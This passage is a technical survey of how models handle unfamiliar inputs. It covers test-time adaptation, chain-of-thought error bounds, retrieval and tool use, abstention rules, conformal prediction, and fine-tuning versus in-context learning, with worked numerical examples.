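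Suppose, as a simplification, that the shared parameter is a constant b added to every logit, and that three images in a batch have logits of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2. One gradient step of size 1 to reduce their total entropy raises b by 0.22 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.37. The logits become 1.87, 1.37 and 0.17, so the third answer changes from no to yes. This corrects an error if fog had lowered all three logits and the third answer should be yes, but it causes an error if the answer should be no. If later batches also lean towards yes, b keeps rising until the model answers yes to almost everything.

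In this example, the confident images determine what happens to the uncertain one, but adaptation can also work without images the model already classifies correctly. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed all such images from the data used for adaptation. Accuracy on separate noisy images still rose by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 when they removed nothing. When they removed every image whose correct label was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain was 7.88 points. Images that the model gets wrong evidently still contain useful information about the noise.

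Their explanation concerns the model's internal features. Early in adaptation, the features of the test images form tighter clusters that stay close to the average features of the training classes, and accuracy rises. After many more steps, the clusters drift away from the training classes and accuracy falls. The clusters tightened in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so their tightness does not show when to stop adapting. Measuring the drift would, but that requires training data, which a system that adapts at inference usually lacks.

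### Collapse to one class

Kang and Guo (2026) show in *CAMA* how entropy minimisation can lead a model to give the same answer for every input. They study models like CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with those of each class name. Blur or noise makes the features of different images more alike. If the image features all lie close enough to one direction, the class name nearest that direction ranks first for every image in the batch.

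From then on, the objective itself favours collapse. Let L be the average entropy in the batch and p̄ the average probability of the top-ranked class. Then

p̄ ≥ e^(−L)

This holds because a prediction with entropy H gives its top class a probability of at least e^(−H), and averaging over the batch preserves the bound. An average entropy of 0.7 means the shared class has at least half the probability, and 0.01 means it has at least 99%. Each gradient step also raises the top logit more than any other, so the top class stays the same. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports that biased predictions also lead to collapse in a model trained on one hospital's images and applied to another's.

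Very low entropy can be a warning sign. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) describes a method that skips high-entropy images, whose gradients are unreliable, and restores the original parameters if the running average of the entropy falls below a threshold. Entropy can also fall without the model learning anything. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies one way this can happen, which is scaling up all the logits to increase confidence without changing any answer.

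Another remedy is to reward variety across the batch by maximising the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. But when all the predictions are identical, this difference is zero whichever class they favour, so maximising it no longer counteracts collapse. Kang and Guo add a penalty for moving away from a reference set of class frequencies. They estimate the reference from how the unadapted model ranks the classes on the first few batches, and keep it fixed. They prove that, in the limiting case of identical predictions, their objective has a single optimum, which gives every class some probability.

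Using the reference assumes little label shift since it was set. If a hospital set the reference in August, it would pull a pneumonia classifier's January predictions towards August's pneumonia rate.

According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the more basic condition for entropy methods is that the model's confidence must stay reasonably well calibrated on the new inputs. Tent's worst reported result came from a model that started out mostly wrong. A classifier trained on handwritten digits had an error rate of 71.3% on photographs of house numbers, and adaptation raised it to 79.8%.

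### Specialisation after generalisation

In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue that updating a model at inference can help even when the input is in-distribution. In the form of test-time training they study, the system finds the training examples most similar to the test input, fine-tunes the model on them with their labels, and then answers. The model has already trained on these examples, so the update adds no new information. They propose that large models still lack the capacity to fit everything at once, and that the update temporarily gives up accuracy on unrelated inputs to better fit those similar to the test input.

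They start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its feature space. They assume that each input activates only s of d₁ possible concepts and that the correct output is a weighted sum of the active ones. The feature space has d₂ dimensions, far fewer than d₁, so the concepts' directions overlap.

For example, suppose three concepts are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the correct output for each concept alone is 1. The vectors add up to zero, so the outputs of any linear function on them also add up to zero, and no linear function can be right on all three. A linear function fitted only to the first two can be right on both. It outputs −2 for the third, but that error doesn't matter if the test input does not contain the third concept.

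Hübotter and colleagues add three hypotheses:

- Inputs with similar features also have similar concepts.
- A few concepts are enough to explain the labels near the test input.
- Fine-tuning on the neighbours tends to find a solution that uses few concepts.

Under these hypotheses, the squared error after TTT is at most on the order of σ² s log(d₁/s)/k, where σ² is the amount of label noise and k is the number of neighbours. For comparison, they construct a case in which the features are a random projection of the concepts and the correct output is always 1. A single linear model trained on all the data then has an average squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁. With d₁ = 4,096 concepts and d₂ = 512 dimensions, that is 0.875, not much better than the error of 1 from always outputting zero. Real networks learn their features, so this case shows that interference can happen but not how much occurs in practice.

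More neighbours improve the bound on TTT's error, but a larger neighbourhood also includes irrelevant concepts and can violate the second hypothesis. Hübotter and colleagues found that an intermediate size worked best on ImageNet. They warn that TTT may not converge if the labels are very noisy or any of the hypotheses is false.

To test the hypotheses, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's features as a longer list in which most entries are zero. It turned CLIP's 512 features for each ImageNet photograph into 4,096 candidate concepts, with 16 active at a time. For each test image, they trained a linear classifier on its 50 nearest neighbours, and training also determined which concepts to ignore. About 180 concepts were active somewhere in a typical neighbourhood, but the classifiers needed only about 40. Their accuracy was 72.64%, compared with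 71.45% for one classifier trained on all the data.

Classifiers trained on the dense features, without being restricted to a few concepts, had almost the same accuracy (72.56%) as the restricted classifiers and made the same predictions about 89% of the time. That fits the third hypothesis but does not prove that the two kinds of classifier use the same concepts. The dense features were the autoencoder's reconstructions of CLIP's features, and using them in place of the originals had already reduced accuracy by about 6%.

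A more direct sign of specialisation comes from applying classifiers tuned for one input to the whole test set:

| Data | One classifier for everything | Tuned for each test input | Tuned for one input, applied to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.57% | 99.01% | 36.38% |
| ImageNet | 78.33% | 79.39% | 77.04% |

On the digits, a small local gain came with a very large loss elsewhere. TTT also helped larger models less, for both images and language, as the argument about limited capacity predicts.

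The theory covers ID inputs. It requires training examples that share the test input's concepts, and none exist for a drug approved after training. The theory also makes gains on OOD inputs harder to interpret, because a model that improves after TTT on shifted data might have improved as much on familiar data.

### Chain of thought as a series of familiar steps

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a bound for chain of thought on new combinations of familiar parts. Here the parts are reasoning steps, and the training data contain neither the full sequence nor the question paired with its final answer. At each of T steps the model reads the current state, writes k tokens (words or word fragments) and adds them to the state. Writing Rᵢ for the expected loss on step i when all the earlier steps are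 correct, the bound is

loss on the final answer ≤ (Bk / log 2) · (R₁ + … + R_T)

where B is the largest loss that a single token can have.

The proof has two cases. If no step has a wrong token, the final loss is the loss on the last step. Otherwise, the final loss is at most B, and the first step with a wrong token has a loss of at least (log 2)/k, because the model can prefer a wrong token only if it gives the right one a probability of at most one half. Multiplying that step's loss by Bk/log 2 therefore gives at least B, which is an upper bound on the final loss.

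Ten steps with a 1% chance of error each give at most a 10% chance of a wrong answer. If the errors are independent and none is corrected, the exact figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Liang and colleagues construct a task that behaves this way, so a general bound cannot avoid summing the errors over the steps. The full bound on the loss is much looser. With 20 tokens per step, it is informative only if the losses on all the steps total less than about 0.035. It explains how errors accumulate but would rarely predict a real model's accuracy.

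If the steps have shifted, the bound gains a term for each step, equal to the largest difference, over all the models under consideration, between the loss on that step in use and in training. Suppose one of the ten steps involves an unfamiliar operation and has an error rate of 30%. The ten error rates then sum to 39%, and the chance of at least one error is 36% if the errors are independent. Splitting a problem into steps avoids the need to have seen the whole problem, but the model can still fail on an unfamiliar step.

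Liang and colleagues tested the theory on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a sequence of operations, such as reversing or duplicating, to a string of Greek letters. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on short sequences and tested it on longer ones.

| Training examples | Writes out steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
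| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Models clearly do better on longer sequences when they write out the steps. But accuracy falls faster than it would if the error rate per step were constant. The model trained on single steps scored 91.8% on three steps, so a constant error rate would give about 77% on nine, but it scored 22.3%. A likely reason is that the steps differed from those in training, where no example included a list of several operations still to do.

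In another test, one operation appeared only in single-step examples. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. The theory also requires each state to contain everything the next step needs. When Liang and colleagues removed the running record of the current string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

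They also fine-tuned models on 30,000 worked solutions from MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.4% before fine-tuning, 79.2% after training with written steps and 19.4% after training on answers alone. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer left accuracy between 78.6% and 79.5%. This is weaker evidence than the Atom-Task results, because MetaMathQA and GSM8K are closely related and they did not control which steps the model had seen in pretraining.

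### Learning to reason from final answers alone

Liang and colleagues assume that the training data show each step. Their theory does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own reasoning and the training rewards successful attempts. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that outcome-based training can produce step-by-step reasoning, but only if the training data include enough simple problems.

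In this task, the input lists the links of two separate n-point chains in no particular order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer can always do this in one step. Many multi-step procedures work, including an inefficient one that moves back and forth along the chain until it happens to reach the end.

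If a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, training makes the model step forward along the chain almost every time, from any starting point. This takes training time proportional to n². If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

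Only short problems give a useful signal at first, because an untrained model sometimes jumps to a distant point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward gives no information about whether its other steps were good. If a fifth of all steps are jumps, the model completes a direct 3-step path without jumping 51% of the time, but a direct 50-step path only about once in 70,000 attempts. What the model learns from short problems makes longer ones manageable.

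The proof covers a very simple transformer, with one layer and no softmax in its attention. It also assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward. To check the result in a more realistic setting, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. They tested it on problems of complexity 15:

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
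|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on the kind of problem in the test gave the worst result, although 52.9% is far from the complete failure to learn in the theorem. Simple problems helped even when the researchers held fixed the number of complexity levels and the share of the hardest problems, so the benefit did not come only from variety. However, a model trained only on very simple problems also failed at complexity 15.

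## Theory of retrieval, tools and abstention

Test-time training and chain of thought use information the system already has in its parameters, its training data or the input. Retrieval and tool calls bring in information from outside the system, and abstention leaves the input to someone else. In their paper on agentic systems, Wang and colleagues base the case for these methods on a limit they call the *parameter coverage ceiling*.

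### The parameter coverage ceiling

Let θ be the parameters of a deployed model f, L the loss and ε the largest acceptable loss. For a set Θ of parameter settings, the reachable inputs are

R(Θ) = { x : some θ′ in Θ gives E[L(f_θ′(x), y)] ≤ ε }

The ceiling is this set when Θ contains every setting of θ that practical adjustment could reach. Wang and colleagues argue that two kinds of input lie outside it. The first requires information that is neither in θ nor derivable from the data available at deployment, such as a recent event or a private document. The second requires a more exact computation than any feasible parameters could perform, such as multiplying twenty-digit numbers.

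Outside resources extend the set of inputs a system can handle. Let R_ext be the inputs that some sequence of searches, tool calls or referrals to a person can handle, with or without the model's help. A system that can use both its parameters and these resources can reach R(Θ) ∪ R_ext, which is larger than R(Θ) whenever the resources can handle an input that the parameters can't. Wang and colleagues call this proposition "tautological by design", since a union always contains its parts. The substantive question is whether the two kinds of input really lie outside R(Θ).

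For missing information, the claim is nearly true by definition, because an update can't add facts that its data lack. But the formal definition requires only that suitable parameters exist, and they do for any single question. For example, fine-tuning could make a model answer "Inter Miami" to every question, which would be correct for the question about Messi. To exclude such cases, "feasible" has to mean feasible for someone who doesn't already know the answer.

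Wang and colleagues deliberately leave the term loosely defined. It covers a few gradient steps on unlabelled inputs for test-time adaptation, and much more for full fine-tuning. If a clinic fine-tuned its model every night on the same documents that a retrieval system would search, yesterday's trial results could be within reach of the parameters. In the argument, only retrieval has access to those documents. The argument is therefore mostly about which method has access to new information, and how soon, rather than about parameters as a way to store it.

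The claim is empirical for exact computation. Wang and colleagues cite *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which found that transformers failed at exact symbolic operations beyond a modest size. Models have changed a great deal since then, so those failures don't establish a limit for current ones. Wang and colleagues also appeal to lower bounds on circuit depth, but those bounds limit what a transformer can do in a single pass. Writing out intermediate steps can get around such a limit, as with the two chains that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied.

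Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit products. If a model gets each product wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, it gets all of them right 67% of the time. With an error rate of 0.01%, it does so 96% of the time. Whether the task is above the ceiling therefore depends on ε and on an error rate that better training might lower. A calculator is still the sensible choice because it uses less compute and is more reliable, but that doesn't make the task impossible for the model. Wang and colleagues also classify decomposing a problem, including by chain of thought, as an external action, which is awkward because it can run entirely on the model's own parameters.

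A real system also covers less than the union, because it sometimes picks the wrong response. Suppose adapting the model would handle 50% of inputs and retrieval would handle a different 30%, so the union is 80%. If the system chooses correctly for three quarters of those inputs and fails on the rest, it handles 60% of all inputs.

Wang and colleagues concede that retrieval can return the wrong documents, tools can give incorrect results, and errors can compound over several steps, so a system may be less reliable than its components. They reply that people can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output, whereas a model's unsupported answer gives them nothing to inspect. This helps only if someone checks the documents and outputs. Wang and colleagues also accept that a full cycle of diagnosis, action and checking is slow, and suggest running it only on inputs that the system flags as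 OOD. An OOD input that the system fails to flag would then get no extra help.

They acknowledge that existing systems may not meet their definition of "agentic", which requires a system to diagnose, choose and check, and also to be able to use an outside resource and update parameters. Good results from retrieval alone therefore support using outside resources, but not the whole cycle.

### Storing facts in weights or in a database

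Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove a different limit. It concerns how many facts a model's parameters can hold even when the training data contain all of them. (The version for the ICLR conference has the title *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.)

A fact here consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings. To be able to store any possible set of facts, it needs at least one setting for each set. If there are N names, and attribute a can take Vₐ values, the number of possible sets is the product of all the Vₐ, raised to the power N. Taking logarithms gives

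P ≥ (N/b) Σₐ log₂ Vₐ

The synthetic biographies in the paper have four attributes: birthplace (7 possible values), birth date (16,800), current address (213) and occupation (100). Each person therefore takes 31.2 bits, or 7.8 bits per fact. Houliston and colleagues cite measurements that put the practical capacity of language models at about 2 bits per parameter, so each fact needs 3.9 parameters. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 2 billion such facts if it stored nothing else, far more than one hospital's documents would contain.

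The bound also assumes that the facts are unrelated. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family more likely to share details, models needed fewer parameters to recall the same number of facts.

For comparison, they construct a transformer that looks facts up in a database:

1. It identifies the attribute from the fixed wording of the question.
2. It writes the opening of a database query for that attribute.
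3. It copies the name from the question into the query.
4. When the database returns a value, it copies the name and the value into an answer.

This takes at most eight transformer blocks. The parameter count grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and does not depend on the number of names or values. The database stores the biographies, which still take up 31.2 bits per person. The proof assumes that the database is correct and that every question follows a known template, so it leaves out most of what makes an input unfamiliar. It also shows only that such a transformer exists, not that training would find it.

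To measure the size needed in practice, Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, and recorded the smallest size that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Without a database, the required size grew by about 8.1 parameters per fact, roughly twice the estimate above. With a database, the required size levelled off at around 1,000 facts.

Below that amount of training data, the models with a database mostly memorised answers instead of learning to query it. On databases of new facts, they did worse than a model that gives the same value for every question. Above it, they learned a general way to write queries, so they could also look up unfamiliar facts in new databases at inference time.

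Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned six pretrained models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text. Smaller models' scores fell more, but even the larger models' scores fell beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to query the database left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps. At inference, however, each answer requires an extra query and a wait for the database.

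### Retrieval as a probability model

A search over ordinary text is less certain than a database lookup, because the documents it returns may not contain the answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can be written as a sum over documents z:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The probability of answer y to question x is p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z), summed over documents z. The retriever gives p(z | x), the weight on each document given the question, and the language model gives p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer given the question and that document. In practice the sum covers only the few highest-ranked documents, with weights that add up to 1. Many systems put all of these documents into one prompt, so the formula only approximates what they compute.

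Suppose a clinician asks for the dose of a new drug, and the search returns two official labels, one for that drug and one for an older drug with a similar name. The language model has a 0.95 probability of giving the dose on the label it reads and a 0.05 probability of giving the other drug's dose. If the retriever gives the right label a weight of 0.8 and the other label 0.2, the probability of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

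Adding the new label to the document collection is necessary, but it does not update the retriever, which is usually a trained model too. The question can therefore be OOD for the retriever. A retriever trained before the new drug existed may treat the new name as a variant of the old one and reverse the weights. The probability of a correct answer then falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. A language model that always read the right label correctly would raise this only to 0.24.

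The system's confidence does not reveal the problem, because it now gives the older drug's dose a probability of 0.77, the same probability it gave the correct dose before. Because the weights add up to 1, the formula can't represent the case where no document is relevant. Developers can add a "no relevant document" option with its own weight, but the retriever then has to detect when it applies. A search for the drug's exact name would avoid this error, because matching letters does not depend on the retriever's training.

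### When to abstain

The best rule for abstaining follows from the penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, abstaining has a penalty of 0.2 and a right answer has none. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − p. This is below 0.2 exactly when p is above 0.8, so the system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. More generally, if the penalty is e for an error and a for abstaining, the threshold is 1 − a/e.

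The rule needs the true probability of being right, while the system has only its stated confidence. The two may agree on familiar inputs and differ on OOD ones:

| Input | Stated confidence | True accuracy | Expected cost of answering | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| OOD | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The system answers in both cases. On the OOD input, its confidence implies an expected loss of 0.1, but its average loss is 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would make it abstain on both inputs. Recalibrating it on familiar data would change nothing, because its confidence is already accurate there.

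If the system can't tell OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, it has to treat them alike. When a share s of inputs is OOD, average accuracy is 0.9 − 0.3s, so answering everything is better than declining everything as long as s is below one third. With s at 10%, the average loss from answering everything is 0.13 per input, and a perfect OOD detector would reduce it to 0.11.

An imperfect detector can increase the average loss. Suppose it catches 80% of the OOD inputs, and the system declines whatever it flags. This reduces the average loss by 0.016 per input, but each familiar input flagged by mistake adds a loss of 0.1. The detector therefore lowers the average loss only if it flags fewer than about 18% of familiar inputs.

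### Guarantees when the test distribution is arbitrary

Some guarantees for abstention do not rely on stated confidence. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows test inputs to come from any distribution Q, including one an adversary designs. The learner uses labelled examples from the training distribution P and a batch of unlabelled inputs from Q to produce a classifier h and a rule for which inputs to reject. With high probability, h answers only a small share of inputs from Q wrongly, and the rule rejects only a small share of inputs from P.

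Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another classifier c, of the same kind, that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet rejected, until no such c exists.

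The proof assumes that one of the available classifiers labels every input correctly. That classifier agrees with h on the training examples, because h makes no errors there. If h's errors on the inputs it still answers made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct classifier would qualify as c and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new inputs from the same distribution.

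Rejectron needs the unlabelled batch. An adversary who finds one image that h misclassifies can submit it thousands of times. A rule fixed before the batch arrives may well accept every copy, but Rejectron can reject them because they make up a large share of the batch.

Zhao's proof about two worlds with identical training data also does not apply to a learner that can abstain, because the learner can avoid the error in both worlds by declining to answer in the unseen region. However, the share of Q's inputs that the system rejects has no fixed limit. It is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance is 1 when the two do not overlap, so a hospital with a completely different scanner could have all its images rejected.

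The guarantee requires the correct labelling to stay the same between training and use, which excludes concept shift. It also requires a limited *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. With n labelled examples and n unlabelled test inputs, the error on Q is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on P at most ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

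ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.10, so the theorem allows an error rate of 20% on Q even for a very simple kind of classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can in general improve on the order of √(d/n), whereas without a shift the error can shrink in proportion to d/n. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least on the order of its parameter count, so the bound guarantees nothing for a model with billions of parameters.

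Goldwasser and colleagues also tested the idea on handwritten letters, training on lower-case letters only and testing on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. A variant of Rejectron that chooses what to reject without using labels rejected mostly capitals and kept accuracy high on the rest. But they warn against this approach when the rejected inputs would come from people whom the training data under-represent. Their example is commercial software that classifies gender from photographs and is highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. In such cases, they recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

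In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the learner accepts or rejects the test distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have low error on the test distribution. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept with high probability. This second condition stops the learner from always rejecting, but it applies only when the inputs haven't shifted, so the learner may reject harmless shifts.

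One of their methods compares *moments*, which are averages of products of up to k input features. If the moments of the test inputs differ too much from those of the training distribution, the learner rejects the test inputs. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies each test input by the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution also nearly agree on the test distribution.

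The method avoids computing the divergence in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which takes exponential time with all known algorithms, even for linear classifiers. But it assumes a simple training distribution, such as a Gaussian, and a suitable family of classifiers, such as linear ones or small decision trees. Klivans and colleagues prove that for some other families, any such learner needs time exponential in the number of input features, even though ordinary learning is much faster.

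When no classifier fits both the training and test labels perfectly, the error guarantee grows with λ, the best joint error from the same bound. Klivans and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable. For example, the mail of the user who counts newsletters as spam can pass the test while the filter still misclassifies the newsletters.

### Weighted conformal prediction

A system can also express doubt by giving a range of answers. *Conformal prediction* produces a range that contains the correct value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, the developer runs the model on labelled examples held back from training and records the size of each error. With 99 such examples, the range for a new input is the model's prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, if the new example and the held-back ones are *exchangeable*,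 meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, but a shift breaks this condition.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each held-back error by w(x), the ratio of the input's probability in use to its probability in training. Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-back patients belong to group A, where the model's error is always 1, and 50 belong to group B, where it is always 5. The unweighted 90% range is ±1. If half of the patients come from group B when the model is in use, that range contains the correct value only half the time. The weights are 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 for group A and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for group B, so each group has half of the total weight. The weighted range is ±5, which contains the correct value for every patient.

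Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input features. They created a shift by resampling the test data, aimed for 90% coverage and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of ranges that contain the correct value, not the share of inputs that a system answers.)

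| Test data | Weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated ratio | 91.0% |

They estimated the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish the unlabelled shifted inputs from the training inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being from the shifted set, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). Weighting also makes coverage vary more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate. The 1,000 patients above have an effective sample size of only about 190 by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

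The method gives the new input its own weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, the 90% range is infinite, so the method in effect abstains. With 99 held-back examples of weight 1, this happens when the new input's weight exceeds 11. If inputs of its kind never occur in training, its weight is undefined and the guarantee does not apply.

The guarantee also assumes covariate shift, meaning that p(y | x) does not change, and that the ratio is known. Estimating the ratio worked with five features, but Tibshirani and colleagues note that it would be difficult with many. They suggest estimating the ratio for a single simple variable, such as ancestry, when that variable accounts for the whole shift. This requires patients of the same ancestry to have the same distribution of features in training and in use. In later work, *Conformal Prediction Under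 Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) allows p(y | x) to change as well, and *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers test inputs whose distribution depends on the training data.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the 90% is an average over inputs. Coverage could be 60% for one sixteenth of patients and 92% for the rest. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, would require ranges of infinite expected length for almost any continuous input.

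## Controlled experiments with known training data

Researchers usually can't tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for a commercial language model, because the developer keeps the pretraining data secret. If a model answers a question about a real city after fine-tuning on an atlas, the answer may have come from the atlas or from pretraining. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts that no training set contains, or by training a model from scratch on data they generated. They then know what the model could have learned, and they can give the same information to a training-time method and an inference-time method.

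### The same facts in the weights or in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught invented facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, either by fine-tuning it on a set of documents or by putting the documents in the prompt without changing its parameters. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to several possible answers, so it could not write out any reasoning first.

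One test used a dataset from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which had found that models fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" fail to answer "Who is A's son?" The dataset has 3,600 training sentences about fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in a sentence that names Daphne Barrington and then gives the title of a work she directed. The test gives the description, and the model must pick the name from four options.

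After fine-tuning on these sentences, the model's accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It preferred the names of other celebrities, which had followed descriptions in training. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the unmodified model was right almost every time. Both models received the same information, but fine-tuning had mostly taught the model to produce descriptions from names.

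Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger set of connected facts. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The training data was 2,200 short articles. If the articles state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, the model should be able to infer that abmes include gruds (a reversal) and that gruds are rony (a syllogism). Each wrong answer option was true of some other category, so the model couldn't find the right answer from familiar words alone.

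In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on both kinds of inference, and slightly better even on rephrased versions of facts in the articles. Fine-tuned models still got some reversals right here, at a rate above chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models can also infer reversals from related facts. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model link eagles with birds, regardless of the order in which the original sentence mentioned them.

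In-context learning gained little on *held-out categories*, where the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else. One possible reason is that the prompt lacked the necessary fact. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts made the model less accurate. The articles overlap, so most facts would still appear in the prompt, but a fact stated only once or twice could easily be missing.

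The advantage of in-context learning also depended on the model and the vocabulary. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model's accuracy with the dataset in its prompt fell considerably.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

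If a model can draw an inference from its prompt but not from its parameters, a developer can have it draw the inference in advance and then train on the result. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the full training set in the prompt and asked, for each document, for everything that followed from combining that document with the rest. They then fine-tuned Gemini on both the original documents and these inferences.

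This raised fine-tuning's performance on the celebrity reversals from near zero to about the level of in-context learning. Fine-tuning also did better than in-context learning on the syllogisms and many of the tests with connected facts. The method helped the smaller model too. The inferences contained no new facts about the invented world, but they made explicit what the original documents only implied.

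The method moves computation from inference to training. Drawing inferences from 2,200 documents, with the full set in the prompt each time, takes about as many long prompts as answering 2,200 questions in context. Ignoring the computation for fine-tuning and any savings from reusing a processed prompt, the method reduces total computation only after about that many questions. It also requires the facts to exist before fine-tuning, and any wrong inference becomes part of the training data.

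How the developer presents the inferences matters too. Augmented training worked better when Lampinen and colleagues split each document into separate one-sentence examples. They argue that if a document states a fact twice, the model can predict the second statement from the first, and so learns less from it.

A preliminary experiment tested how well models learn a procedure rather than facts. "Derivatoids" are made-up rules that resemble the rules for derivatives: sin becomes "meep", 35ˣ becomes x³⁵, and a product u × v becomes v × u plus the product of the two transformed parts. The test combined types of expression in ways the examples had not shown. In-context learning did better when there were few examples, while fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew. Models handled new combinations about as well as familiar ones.

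Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each answer began with a line naming the types of expression involved, but the same line placed after the answer did not help. This suggests that the benefit came mostly at inference, from writing the line before answering, as in chain of thought. But with the celebrities, the added inferences helped even though the model wrote nothing before its answer was scored.

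### Learning an invented language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different result with strings of meaningless symbols. The strings came from *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one of these languages, a symbol turns into either 987 or 87 with equal probability, and higher-level rules arrange such pieces into longer strings. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 example strings and no instructions. They used the best setting for each method, such as the best number of passes through the data for fine-tuning.

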